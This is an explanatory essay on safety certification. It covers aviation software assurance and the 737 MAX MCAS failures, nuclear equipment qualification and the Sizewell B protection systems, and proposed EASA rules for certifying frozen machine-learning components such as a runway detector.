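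Development tools need qualification under DO-330 if engineers rely on their output without checking it. The standard has five levels, and a program that generates flight code must meet stricter requirements than one that measures test coverage, because the code generator could put an error into the aircraft, while the coverage tool could only fail to reveal one.

### Who approves the design, and what happens when it changes

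Industry bodies write most of these documents. RTCA, an American nonprofit, publishes the DO series jointly with its European counterpart EUROCAE, which also has a working group on neural networks. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) decide whether to accept the standards as a way of complying with the law, and whether a particular aircraft complies.

*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* explains that authorities certify software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine. They approve the whole design with a type certificate, and each aircraft built to that design then needs its own certificate of airworthiness.

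A regulator could not check every document itself, so the FAA authorizes some of the manufacturer's engineers to approve work on its behalf and supervises them. Most aviation authorities delegate in some form, partly because manufacturers employ so many of the experts.

After certification, the first step in controlling a change is to classify it as minor or major. (These terms are separate from the severity classes.) A minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or other characteristics that bear on airworthiness, and every other change is major. A manufacturer can add a major change to its existing type certificate, while another company needs a supplemental type certificate. If a change is extensive enough to require a substantially complete new investigation, the applicant needs a new type certificate.

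The changed parts of an old design generally have to meet current rules, with exceptions, but parts the change does not affect can stay under the older rules. At a minimum, the FAA expects the applicant to assess how any modification affects the existing safety analysis.

Airlines must report specified failures and defects once the aircraft is in service. If the FAA finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design, it can issue an airworthiness directive, a legally binding order to inspect, repair or restrict them.

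### How the 737 MAX passed

In 2012, Boeing applied to certify the MAX as a changed version of the 737, a 1967 design. The MAX's larger engines tended to pitch the nose up at high angles of attack. Boeing countered this with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which followed much the same three-part rule as the code above.

Boeing classed an unwanted MCAS activation as major, and *Boeing 737 MAX Safe to Fly?* (Hampton and Daniels, 2021) describes the consequences. The probability target was 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, which a single device can usually meet, so Boeing let MCAS act on one angle-of-attack vane. The software needed only level C assurance. Boeing could analyze individual component failures in less detail, and the FAA would not normally have joined the software audits for an established supplier. A catastrophic classification would have made the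 probability target 10,000 times stricter and ruled out dependence on one vane.

The choice depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would quickly recognize the movement, trim the aircraft back and, if the problem continued, switch off the electric trim. Boeing tested this in a simulator, but *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, found that engineers had simulated only the stabilizer's movement and not a faulty vane, which would also have set off a false stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude. Boeing had some warning that its assumption might be wrong, because in 2012 one test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result catastrophic.

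MCAS also became more powerful during development. At first it could move the stabilizer by 0.6 degrees at high speed. Boeing later extended it to low speeds, where it could move the stabilizer by 2.5 degrees. It could also act again five seconds after the pilots had trimmed the aircraft, if the vane still indicated a high angle. Boeing reasoned that repeated activations would be no worse than one, because the crew would correct each of them.

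Accounts differ on how thoroughly Boeing rechecked the hazard after this change. Hampton and Daniels say Boeing ran no further simulator tests of the hazard, but the NTSB reports that pilots evaluated the revised function in a motion simulator and that Boeing kept the same classification. An international panel found no documented safety analysis after revision C of the software requirements, although the aircraft entered service with revision E.

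On October 29, 2018, the left vane on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes before the aircraft crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On March 10, 2019, a vane on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read about 59 degrees higher than the other. The crew switched off the electric trim, as the instructions directed, but Hampton and Daniels explain that aerodynamic forces had made the manual trim wheel impossible to turn. The crew apparently switched the electric trim back on, MCAS activated again, and all 157 people on board died.

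On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same fault and landed safely after switching off the electric trim. The response Boeing expected was therefore possible, but too unreliable to be the main protection. The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently from one another and that none responded as assumed in the safety assessment.

### What the investigations found

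Indonesia's final report listed nine contributing factors (Molloy, *Lion Air Flight 610*, 2019). It criticized the airline's maintenance and pilots as well as Boeing. It found that the design and certification of MCAS "did not adequately consider the likelihood of loss of control" (quoted in Anchorage Daily News, *Indonesia’s devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification*, 2019). A Florida repair shop had miscalibrated the vane sensor, and the FAA revoked the shop's certificate on the day the report came out (Los Angeles Times, *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash*, 2019).

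The FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a panel from NASA, the FAA and nine other aviation authorities, to examine how it had certified the 737 MAX's flight controls. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concluded that the FAA had followed its procedure for changed aircraft. The procedure worked for individual changes but did not adequately address their combined effects or how pilots would interact with them.

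Boeing's records made those effects hard to see. Its engineers had spread the description of MCAS across several documents, kept their assumptions separate from the requirements, and left some requirements untraceable. Boeing had also analyzed a "worst case" in which one vane failed completely and the other gave a false reading. Because this case was already catastrophic, Boeing did not update the analysis when it added MCAS, and so missed the danger of a single false reading, which takes only one fault to produce.

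JATR also found that the FAA was short of staff. Boeing had about 1,500 people in its delegated certification organization, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers. The FAA at first kept the review of MCAS-related safety documents for itself, then delegated it to Boeing. The panel believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. It also saw signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on the engineers acting for the FAA, though it did not object to delegation itself.

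Better staffing might not have been enough, because Boeing employees also withheld information, and reviewers can question a weak assumption only if they know the applicant has made it. In January 2021, Boeing resolved a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA, with a penalty of $243.6 million. The Justice Department said employees had concealed material information about the aircraft's operation.

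### What changed afterward

The FAA's own review (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues. The directive that returned the MAX to service in the United States, after 20 months on the ground, addressed both. MCAS now compares the readings from the two vanes and shuts off if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. It can act only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high. Pilots can always overcome it with the control column, and they also receive simulator training. EASA and Canada's regulator wanted a third source of angle-of-attack data, because a disagreement between two vanes doesn't show which one is wrong, but they did not make it a condition of the aircraft's return.

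In 2020, Congress passed a certification reform law that authorized penalties for supervisors who interfere with employees acting for the FAA and ended bonuses that rewarded FAA staff for meeting manufacturers' schedules. Under FAA guidance revised in 2024, manufacturers that count on pilots to control a hazard should verify that the warning appears, that pilots will recognize it, and that they can act in time. If pilots may not respond as expected, the manufacturer should consider the consequences and decide whether to change the system.

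These reforms target the right weakness, but they leave much to judgment. The FAA still considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of a crew error. A manufacturer can therefore calculate a precise failure probability for a vane while relying on expert opinion about how the crew will respond, which determines how dangerous the failure is.

### Has certified software ever caused a crash?

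MCAS commands repeatedly pushed the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines aircraft toward the ground before they crashed, so in ordinary language the software was one of the causes. Security Boulevard's *Making the skies safe and secure with DO-178C compliance* (2018), published three months before the Lion Air crash, said that deaths caused by software were "unheard of in civil aviation". That claim is no longer tenable in its broad form.

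*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) states that no commercial crash has been attributed to "a failure in software" certified under DO-178. This is defensible only if "failure" excludes unsafe requirements, as it did for Daniels and Tudor. *A Promise Theoretic Account of the Boeing 737 Max MCAS Algorithm Affair* (2020) argues that no amount of conventional software testing could have fixed the requirements for MCAS.

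The Boeing 737 MAX was supposed to alert pilots when its two angle-of-attack vanes disagreed, but a supplier's mistake meant the alert worked only on aircraft with an optional display. Boeing's tests missed the error, which affected more than 80% of the fleet, including both aircraft that crashed. Hampton and Daniels count the missing alert among the reasons the Lion Air crew were poorly equipped to diagnose the problem. Nobody can show that the alert would have saved them, so it is unclear whether the error was a cause of the crash. But certification failed to catch this unintended software behavior, which left the pilots with less information.

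Levy and Perl think aviation's record proves that regulators can set verifiable numerical safety thresholds for highly complex systems, and they propose something similar for AI. Aviation does set such thresholds, but the probability calculations cover hardware failures and other events with measurable rates. For software, neither compliance with DO-178C nor the past safety record establishes a failure rate.

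## How nuclear plant equipment and control systems are qualified

An airliner uses most of its equipment on every flight, so many faults show up in service. Much of the safety equipment in a nuclear plant is needed only in an accident that will probably never happen. Engineers cannot stage that accident in a working reactor, so they simulate it in a laboratory and test a sample of the equipment that they have first aged to the end of its working life.

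### A pressure transmitter inside containment

A pressure transmitter in a nuclear plant can measure the pressure of the water that cools the reactor's core and convert it into an electrical signal. If a large pipe carrying this water breaks, the pressure falls, and the signals from the transmitter and its duplicates cause the protection system to shut the reactor down and start emergency cooling. The transmitter is inside the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, so the same break surrounds it with hot steam and radioactive water.

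American plants must qualify such equipment under 10 CFR 50.49, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule titled *Environmental qualification of electric equipment important to safety for nuclear power plants* (eCFR). The rule covers equipment that must work during or after an accident, other equipment whose failure could interfere with it, and certain instruments for monitoring the plant afterward. It does not cover equipment in "mild" locations, where conditions never get much worse than in normal operation.

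The plant's owner first records what the transmitter has to do in an accident, the electrical supply it needs, and the conditions where it is mounted. The owner needs curves of temperature and pressure over time for the most severe accident in which the transmitter must work. Many plants spray a chemical mixture into the containment to cool it. If a single failure in the spray system could make the mixture harsher, the owner has to assume the harsher mixture.

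The usual test method comes from IEEE 323, a standard of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. White and Konnik (2017), in *IEEE 323-2003 to IEC/IEEE 6078-323*, trace the standard to a 1971 trial version and say that aging was added in 1974. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) accepted the 1974 edition in *Environmental Qualification of Certain Electric Equipment Important to Safety* (1984). Since 2023 the NRC has endorsed a newer international edition, with some exceptions.

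### Twenty years in forty days

A new transmitter might survive an accident that would destroy a 20-year-old one with brittle seals. Section 50.49 therefore requires testers to age the sample to its end-of-life condition before the accident test. They usually do this in an oven, because heat speeds up the chemical reactions that degrade plastics and rubber. The Arrhenius formula gives the speed-up:

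service time / oven time = exp[(E/k) × (1/T_service − 1/T_oven)]

Here E is the activation energy, which measures how strongly the reaction depends on temperature. k is Boltzmann's constant (8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin), and the temperatures are in kelvin.

Emerson's *Rosemount 3150 Series Nuclear Qualified Pressure Transmitter Portfolio* gives the Rosemount 3154 a qualified life of 20 years at 48.9 °C (322.05 K). Suppose, for illustration, that this life depends on a seal with an activation energy of 0.8 electronvolts, and that the oven runs at 120 °C (393.15 K). The activation energy divided by Boltzmann's constant is about 9,284 K, and the reciprocals of the two temperatures differ by 0.0005616 per kelvin. Their product is 5.21, so the seal ages about e^5.21, or 184, times faster in the oven. About 40 days there would age it as much as 20 years (7,305 days) at 48.9 °C.

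The result is very sensitive to the inputs. If the activation energy is actually 0.7, the same 40 days represent only about ten and a half years of service. If it is 0.8 but the transmitter's part of the containment is 10 °C hotter than the owner thought, they represent about eight and a half years. The formula also assumes that the same reaction dominates in the oven and in the plant, which becomes less likely as the oven gets hotter. Engineers would need 20 years to check a 20-year prediction, whereas they can check a sterilizer's kill rate in each new batch of spores.

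If aging a sample to the full installed life is impractical, the rule allows the owner to qualify the equipment for a shorter life. The owner must replace or refurbish the equipment when that life ends, unless continuing tests show that it has more life left.

### Radiation, an earthquake and steam

Next, the testers irradiate the aged sample. The dose must cover normal operation over the equipment's installed life plus the worst accident. Emerson's *Nuclear Pressure Transmitters* lists a limit of 112 megarads for the 3154N, more than 200,000 times the dose that typically kills a person. Laboratories deliver the dose much faster than a plant would. A fast dose damages some plastics less than the same dose spread over decades, because oxygen has less time to diffuse in and react, so the rule requires testers to account for the dose rate. They must also consider combined effects if, for example,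 heat and radiation together do more damage than either would alone.

50.49 does not cover earthquakes, and plants commonly use another standard, IEEE 344, to qualify equipment for them. Testers can bolt the transmitter to a shake table as it will be mounted in the plant, then reproduce the floor's motion at that point in the building. The 3154N's limit is a peak floor acceleration of 8.5 g. Testers monitor the transmitter's output during the shaking because it could send a false reading when the plant needs an accurate one, even if it recovers afterward.

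Finally, the testers put the transmitter in a sealed chamber and let in steam, following the accident curve. Emerson lists accident steam of up to 435 °F (224 °C) for this model. The transmitter passes if its readings stay within the required accuracy for as long as the plant would need them.

The test conditions must be harsher than the predicted ones. If the owner calculates a peak of 420 °F at the transmitter's location, a test at 435 °F leaves a margin of 15 °F. Under 50.49, the margin must cover variations between production units and errors in the test instruments, and it is in addition to any caution in the accident calculation.

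### What one surviving transmitter proves

Passing this sequence shows that the design can withstand the accident and that no material or joint in it has an obvious weakness. It does not establish a failure rate. If a laboratory tests one transmitter and it survives, the result only rules out failure probabilities above 95%, at 95% confidence. If it tests three and all survive, that bound falls to 63%. The owner then relies on factory quality control to make sure that the other transmitters are like the sample.

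Section 50.49 also allows the owner to test a similar item instead of an identical one, or to use experience with similar equipment under similar conditions, if an analysis shows why the evidence applies to the equipment being qualified. The owner can also use a partial test to support a broader analysis, but cannot rely on analysis alone.

Installing equipment differently from how it was tested can also invalidate the evidence. In the manual for the older Rosemount 1154 transmitter, Emerson explains that qualification testing defined interfaces between the transmitter and its surroundings, and that these are essential to meeting IEEE 323. If a plant seals the cable entry differently from the laboratory, steam may get into the housing even though it passed the test.

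Many plants opened before these methods existed. The UN's nuclear agency, the IAEA (1998), described a lack of equipment qualification as a common weakness of older plants. The NRC does not require American owners to requalify equipment they had to qualify under guidelines from around 1979. Replacement parts must meet the current rule unless there are "sound reasons to the contrary". Aviation rules make a similar exception for the unchanged parts of an old aircraft design.

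### Four channels that fail together

The transmitter's signal goes to a protection system, which shuts the reactor down when necessary. These systems usually have several channels, each with its own sensors, power supply and wiring. The Sizewell B plant in England has four channels, and the system acts when any two signal that action is needed.

Suppose each of the four channels has a 1% chance of failing when needed, and the system fails when at least three of them do. If the channels fail independently, the probability of system failure is about 4 × 0.01³, or four in a million. But suppose 5% of channel failures have a cause that disables all four channels at once, such as a calibration mistake that a technician repeats on each one. The probability of system failure is then at least 0.05 × 0.01, or five in ten thousand, more than a hundred times higher, and adding a fifth channel would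 hardly reduce it.

Engineers call this common-cause failure, and it limits the reliability they can claim for most redundant systems. In *The reliability of the Sizewell ‘B’ reactor protection system*, Daly and Orme (1992) found that the assumed rate of these failures, not the rate of random faults, limited the reliability claims for both of the plant's protection systems.

Software makes the problem worse. Designers want protection software to be deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same output within a known time. So they avoid programming features that make timing or memory use hard to predict. But if four channels run identical deterministic programs on nearly identical inputs, a fault that defeats one will probably defeat all four at the same time.

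The main remedy is diversity, which means performing the same function in different ways. For example, a reactor might shut down on either low pressure or high temperature, with different sensors and equipment for each. Diversity between two programs helps less than it seems to, for the reasons the Knight and Leveson experiment revealed. *The use of computers in safety-critical applications* (Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield, 1998) suggests as a rule of thumb that such diversity improves reliability by little more than a factor of ten. The report came from a study group that advised Britain's nuclear safety authorities.

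Designers also try to keep protection systems separate from the systems that run the plant day to day, because one fault could otherwise both upset the reactor and disable the equipment meant to respond. Connections to outside networks create another risk. The NRC (2023) endorsed, with clarifications, IEEE's criteria for developing and operating programmable safety devices in a secure environment.

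### The argument for Sizewell B

Sizewell B has a computer-based primary protection system and a hard-wired secondary one. According to Hansard (1989), the primary system protects against all faults, while the secondary covers the "less unlikely" ones. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, puts the limit for the two systems together at one failure in ten million demands. This limit of 10⁻⁷ is the product of the failure probabilities per demand for the primary system (10⁻³) and the secondary (10⁻⁴).

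That multiplication relies on the secondary system being simple hardware, so that no software fault can affect both systems. This is a good argument against shared software faults, but it does not exclude every common cause of failure, since two teams using different technology could still make the same mistake about how the reactor will behave.

In 1991, a minister told Parliament that inspectors would not consent to the operation of the primary system's software until the operator, Nuclear Electric, made an acceptable safety case (Hansard, *Sizewell B*). The inspectors believed no one could convincingly calculate the software's reliability in advance, so they asked for two kinds of evidence instead. The supplier had to show that it had specified, written and tested the software carefully, and people independent of the supplier had to search the finished product for faults. ONR now calls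 these production excellence and independent confidence building.

Nuclear Electric's independent assessment took about as much effort as the development. *The Rigorous Retrospective Static Analysis of the Sizewell ‘B’ Primary Protection System* (Ward, 1993) covers one part, in which analysts examined the code mathematically without running it. *Dynamic testing of the primary protection system* (Tooley and Stokes, 1992) describes another, in which testers fed simulated plant signals into a representative set of the equipment.

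The assessors agreed that this evidence supported the 10⁻³ claim. Littlewood and colleagues report that others wanted statistical testing with realistic simulated demands to increase confidence in the same claim. The study group could find no objective principle for deciding whether the extra confidence was necessary.

The extra testing would not have taken very long. Each test took about five minutes, so the 4,600 demands without a failure needed for 99% confidence in 10⁻³ would take 16 days of continuous running, and a claim of 10⁻⁴ would take 160 days. Building test equipment that assessors can trust is probably harder. Statistical testing later supported the 10⁻³ figure, and ONR now highly recommends such testing for systems that act on demand, though it still judges software mainly on design evidence.

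ONR also caps the claims that a plant can make for any single computer-based system:

| Safety class | Failure probability per demand that ONR initially accepts | Lowest it normally accepts with stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most important) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

If a function needs to be more reliable than one failure in 10,000 demands, ONR expects a simple hardware backup. In exceptional cases it may accept two different computer systems instead, but it considers how to prove them independent an open question. A major advantage of the cap is that testers can check claims within it. A fair objection is that 10⁻⁴ is a judgment about current methods, and ONR accepts that better software engineering might one day justify a lower figure.

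### Buying ordinary parts

Few manufacturers want to maintain a special quality program for the small nuclear market. American plants can still use an ordinary commercial part in a safety role after commercial-grade dedication, a process that gives reasonable assurance that the part will perform its safety function as well as one made under the NRC's quality rules.

The plant or a specialist company identifies the part's critical characteristics, which are the properties it needs to do its safety job. For a relay, these might include its switching voltage, switching speed and contact material. The plant or company then verifies these characteristics by testing and inspecting the delivered part. It may also audit the supplier, watch the part being made or study its service record. Dedication doesn't replace environmental qualification, because a relay can have all the right properties at room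 temperature and still fail in steam.

The method works less well for parts that contain software, because an inspector cannot measure the absence of programming faults the way they can measure a switching voltage. Britain has the same difficulty with "smart" instruments, which contain a small processor. ONR expects plants to show that any extra functions cannot interfere with the safety function, and to make reasonable efforts to obtain the source code, which manufacturers may refuse to release. For the least demanding uses, ONR may accept published results from an accredited test house as part of the evidence.

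A long sales history is also weak evidence if the product keeps changing. Littlewood and colleagues reviewed data on industrial software and found that some products were less reliable after years of use than one might expect, partly because suppliers kept adding features.

### Which changes need permission

Under 10 CFR 50.59, a plant's owner can make a change without the NRC's prior approval if the change does not alter the operating limits in the license and meets none of eight criteria. The owner needs a license amendment if, for example, the change would more than minimally increase the likelihood of an accident, or create the possibility of an accident or malfunction unlike those already analyzed.

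Replacing the old transmitter with an identical one passes easily, but replacing all four with a digital model is harder to judge. Each new transmitter may be more accurate and less likely to fail, but if all four run the same program, they could fail together in a way the plant's safety analysis doesn't cover. The owner would then need the NRC's approval.

A plant may be unable to change its software because proving the change safe is too difficult. Littlewood and colleagues report that the design of the protection software at Canada's Darlington plant made it infeasible to show that later changes would be harmless. The plant therefore could not get permission to modify the software after commissioning, which had serious cost implications over its lifetime. ONR also expects a plant to retest all its protection software after rebuilding it with a new version of the compiler, the program that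 translates source code into machine instructions, unless the plant can show that the machine code is unchanged.

### Rules in America, goals in Britain

American regulation is more prescriptive than British regulation. Section 50.49 lists the conditions an owner must consider, the records to keep and the acceptable kinds of evidence. British regulators set a goal and leave the owner to propose how to meet it. The owner has to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable", which means adding safety measures until the cost becomes disproportionate to the benefit. In the safety case, the owner explains why it thinks it has done enough, and it must keep the document up to date for the life of the plant.

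Prescriptive rules specify what a company has to produce and make plants easier to compare, but they are slow to adapt to new technology. Goals adapt more easily. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation*, a 2021 study for ONR, found Britain's principles strong enough to apply even to AI, although the supporting guidance would need work. But goals also leave more room for argument. Littlewood and colleagues observe that companies tend to adopt cheap safety measures with little debate but are tempted to argue that expensive ones are not reasonably practicable.

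The difference between the American and British approaches is easy to exaggerate. The NRC's guides on IEEE standards describe acceptable methods without making them compulsory, and ONR's limit of 10⁻⁴ is about as specific as any American rule.

Both countries draw on the same international bodies. The IAEA publishes safety standards and advice, but national regulators license the plants. IEEE and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write detailed engineering standards, which matter in practice when a regulator endorses them or a company cites them in a safety case. IEEE and IEC used to publish separate standards on the same subjects. According to the World Nuclear Association (2024), they agreed to cooperate in 2002 and established a procedure for writing joint standards in 2008. The current successor to IEEE 323 is a joint standard, IEC/IEEE (2016), which also covers how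 to update a qualification after equipment is modified.

### American rule changes in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to license reactors faster. In October 2026, the NRC finalized its first major change to reactor regulations under the order. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026), companies applying to build commercial reactors can now use test data and analyses from demonstration reactors run under the Department of Energy or the Department of War. Applicants must still meet the NRC's requirements and must identify any differences in design, site or hazards that could affect safety. This resembles the existing rule for a transmitter, where a test of a similar item counts if an analysis shows the differences don't matter.

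A second rule reduces independent review by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that Congress created to advise the NRC. In November 2026, the NRC announced that it would focus the committee's reviews on novel designs and other issues important to safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The NRC argues that experts should spend their time where they are most useful. But someone has to decide in advance what counts as novel, and the 737 MAX shows that a dangerous change can look routine at that stage.

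The NRC also proposed a much broader licensing overhaul in July 2026. Patel (2026), in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, described the 553-page proposal as possibly the most consequential in a generation. As of July 9, 2026, Section 50.49 had not changed since 2015.

### How nuclear differs from aviation

Nuclear engineers have far less service experience to learn from than aviation engineers. Britain has nine operating reactors, and UK government figures show that only one, Sizewell B, is a pressurized water reactor. If its protection system faced one real demand a year, it would take 4,600 years to collect the evidence that 16 days of simulated testing can provide. Airliners of a single type can fly millions of hours in a few years, so a fault missed in certification is more likely to show up in service, sometimes with fatal results.

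Nuclear equipment also stays in place for a long time. A transmitter with a 20-year qualified life may need replacing more than once before the plant closes, possibly after its manufacturer has stopped making it. Aircraft last for decades too, but airlines can take them out of service for inspection much more easily than a plant can open its containment.

Reactors and aircraft differ most in what happens after a failure: a reactor can shut down, whereas an aircraft needs some of its systems to keep working until it lands. The reactor still needs cooling after shutdown, but if the core is damaged, the fuel cladding, reactor vessel and containment may hold most of the radioactive material. Designers can therefore set lower reliability requirements for each system, including software targets that testers can check.

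Engineers combine these layers in a probabilistic risk assessment. Suppose a fault that calls for shutdown occurs once in ten years, the two protection systems both fail once in ten million demands, and the containment then fails one time in ten. The estimated frequency of a major release through this sequence is 0.1 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.1, or one in a billion years. Each factor is far easier to support with evidence than the final result, but multiplying them is valid only if each later figure accounts for the earlier failures. For example, an accident violent enough to disable the protection systems might also damage the containment.

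Software is hard to include in these calculations because risk assessments generally use best estimates, while regulators want cautious figures when they judge a protection system. Under ONR's guide, a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ requires about 7,000 failure-free tests for a best estimate (50% confidence) and 46,000 for 99% confidence. If analysts combine the cautious figure for software with best estimates for pumps and valves, software can appear to dominate the plant's risk merely because its figure is more cautious. A research project for ONR found that analysts lacked guidance on how to avoid this.

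## The case for extending existing regimes to frozen and bounded AI

Once training ends, a neural network is software with fixed parameters. It has a version number, runs on a known computer, and engineers can build it so that the same input always gives the same output. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the SAE International and EUROCAE committee writing aviation's standard for machine learning (ML), states, "Once deployed, an ML model is software". People who want to extend the existing regimes conclude that regulators can treat such a model much like other software. They would restrict the AI to what the regime can handle and find substitutes for the evidence machine learning can't supply.

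Supporters of extending existing regimes see little reason to start again. Aviation already has hazard classes, change control, accident investigators and regulators who can ground a fleet, and none of these depends on how the software was made. Providing evidence about the software itself is harder. The committee found three gaps in the current standards. The standards assume that engineers design from explicit requirements, whereas data shapes an ML model. They also assume that people can read and audit the design, which people can't do directly with a complex network. Finally, they call for source code that traces back to functional requirements, but nobody can trace a network's individual parameters that way.

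Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, add that structural coverage becomes useless. Every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can give 100% coverage. The four tests that caught a mistyped `or` in the stabilizer code have no equivalent here. The proposed substitutes look like this:

| Evidence for ordinary software | Why it fails for a neural network | Proposed substitute |
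|---|---|---|
| Links from requirements to lines of code | Nobody can interpret single parameters | A declared operating domain, and records linking each model version to its data and training |
| Structural coverage | One input exercises the whole network | Proof that the data cover the operating domain |
| Review of the design | People cannot follow it | Tests of accuracy and stability on unfamiliar data, with explanations of outputs where possible |

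Nobody yet knows how good these substitutes are, so supporters also want to limit the damage if the substitutes turn out to be weak. The European regulator, EASA, will at first refuse machine learning in components that need assurance level A or B, the levels for catastrophic and hazardous failures.

Capping AI at less critical functions protects passengers only if the hazard assessment correctly identifies those functions. Boeing's assessment put MCAS at level C, so a neural network doing the same job could have qualified under the cap.

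### What EASA has proposed

EASA published its first proposed AI rules, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on November 10, 2025. They set general requirements for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA classifies each system by how much authority the AI has, as well as by how much harm a failure could do. These AI levels are separate from software assurance levels A to E:

| AI level | What the AI does | Who decides |
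|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collects and analyzes information in the background | The AI has no link to any decision |
| 1A and 1B | Helps a person take in information (1A) or choose an action (1B) | The person |
| 2A and 2B | Acts automatically toward the person's goal (2A) or a shared goal (2B) | The AI, with a person overseeing it and able to override it |
| 3A and 3B | Runs an operation with a person on call (3A) or with nobody involved (3B) | The AI |

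A runway detector that draws a box on the pilot's display would be level 1A. If it also recommended abandoning the landing, it would be level 1B. Even a level 1A system can be dangerous, because a pilot may trust a box drawn around the wrong strip of tarmac.

The November proposal covers levels 1 and 2 and leaves generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. It would require a company to define each system's operating domain and show that its training and test data represent the conditions there. The company would also have to set measurable performance indicators and watch for deviations once the system is in service.

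The central requirement is learning assurance, which means evidence that the data, training and testing of a model were adequate for its use. Under EASA's definition, the developer must do enough planned work to show that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process. The model must also meet its requirements, cope with data it hasn't seen and tolerate disturbances to its inputs.

EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It suggests asking applicants whether the role they expect the person to play is realistic in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones. Boeing's assumption about how pilots would respond to MCAS was unrealistic in abnormal conditions. The people using the system need explanations they can act on in the time available, while engineers and accident investigators need recorded data and more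 technical explanations.

A certified system may not keep learning in operation. An airline could collect images of runways that its detector missed, but the detector could not adjust itself between flights. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says developers should train offline and introduce new versions through controlled, documented changes. Medical-device regulators in the United States can approve a plan for some such changes in advance.

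EASA also has a legal reason for writing these rules. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for high-risk systems on risk management, data, transparency and human oversight. These apply to aviation through the sector's own law, because Article 108 requires the European Commission to take them into account when it adopts certain rules under the civil aviation regulation. EASA's proposal is meant to put the requirements in terms that aviation engineers can use.

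In July 2026, a law called the Digital Omnibus amended both the AI Act and the aviation regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a commentary on the amendments, describes the aviation change as a technical correction. The European Parliament's *Digital Omnibus on AI* says the change is meant to apply the high-risk requirements consistently in civil aviation. The law also postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules, some to December 2027 and others to 2028.

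### A runway detector, stage by stage

Conventional aircraft software follows a V-shaped process. Engineers work down from requirements to code, then back up through tests of the code, the equipment and the aircraft. EASA adds a second V for data and training, which makes the process W-shaped. EASA's *First usable guidance for Level 1 machine learning applications* lists the stages and uses a visual landing system as an example. Suppose a company is developing a neural network that finds the runway in images from an onboard camera.

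The company first sets requirements, such as how often the network must find the runway and how accurately it must place the edges of its box. It also defines the operating domain. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) uses a cone-shaped region of normal landing approaches, set by allowed ranges for six parameters. The runway must have its distinctive markings and be fully visible in clear daylight, and the aircraft may be inside the approach cone of only one runway, a condition that parallel runways could violate. Reviewers can then compare the requirements and domain with how airlines will use the detector.

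Choosing the domain is difficult, and EASA has given developers little guidance on the concepts involved. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), by researchers at the German Aerospace Center, proposes its own method for that reason. If the company forgets a condition that affects the images, such as a wet runway reflecting the sun, all its later evidence could look complete without covering that condition.

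Next the company collects and labels images. It has to show that they are accurate, represent the domain and leave no important gaps. To look for gaps, it can divide the domain into small boxes and check each one, as EASA suggests. Dividing each of the six parameters into ten ranges gives a million boxes, so a collection of 100,000 images would leave at least 90% of them empty. Adding four parameters, perhaps for sunlight, haze, runway width and camera vibration, raises the count to ten billion. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) calls this kind of completeness "a significant engineering hurdle".

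The company then splits the images into training, tuning and final test sets. In the landing study, researchers put all images of a given runway in the same set. Otherwise the network could do well in the test by recognizing airports it had already seen. The data stage produces labeled and documented image sets, a record of where each came from, and a description of where coverage is sparse.

Training yields a frozen model and a record of how the company made it, including the data, settings and software. If the company wants credit for the training process, it must qualify the training tools. EASA prefers that companies rely on the finished model instead, which avoids qualifying a large and frequently updated collection of ML software.

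The company now tests the trained model on the images it held back. EASA wants a quantified limit on how much worse the model might do on new data. Suppose the company held back 200 runways with 50 images of each, and the network found the runway in all 10,000 images. If the images were independent, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of 0.03% on the miss rate, with 95% confidence. But images of the same runway look alike, so the network may tend to succeed or fail on a runway as a whole. In that case, the company has only 200 independent tests, and the limit rises to 1.5%. Lowering the limit to one in 100,000 would require testing 300,000 runways without a miss.

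Other aircraft systems therefore need to check the detector's output. If satellite positioning or a ground-based landing aid gives an independent position, the aircraft can reject a box in the wrong place. Engineers then have to show that the two sources won't fail together, which they already know how to do for ordinary equipment.

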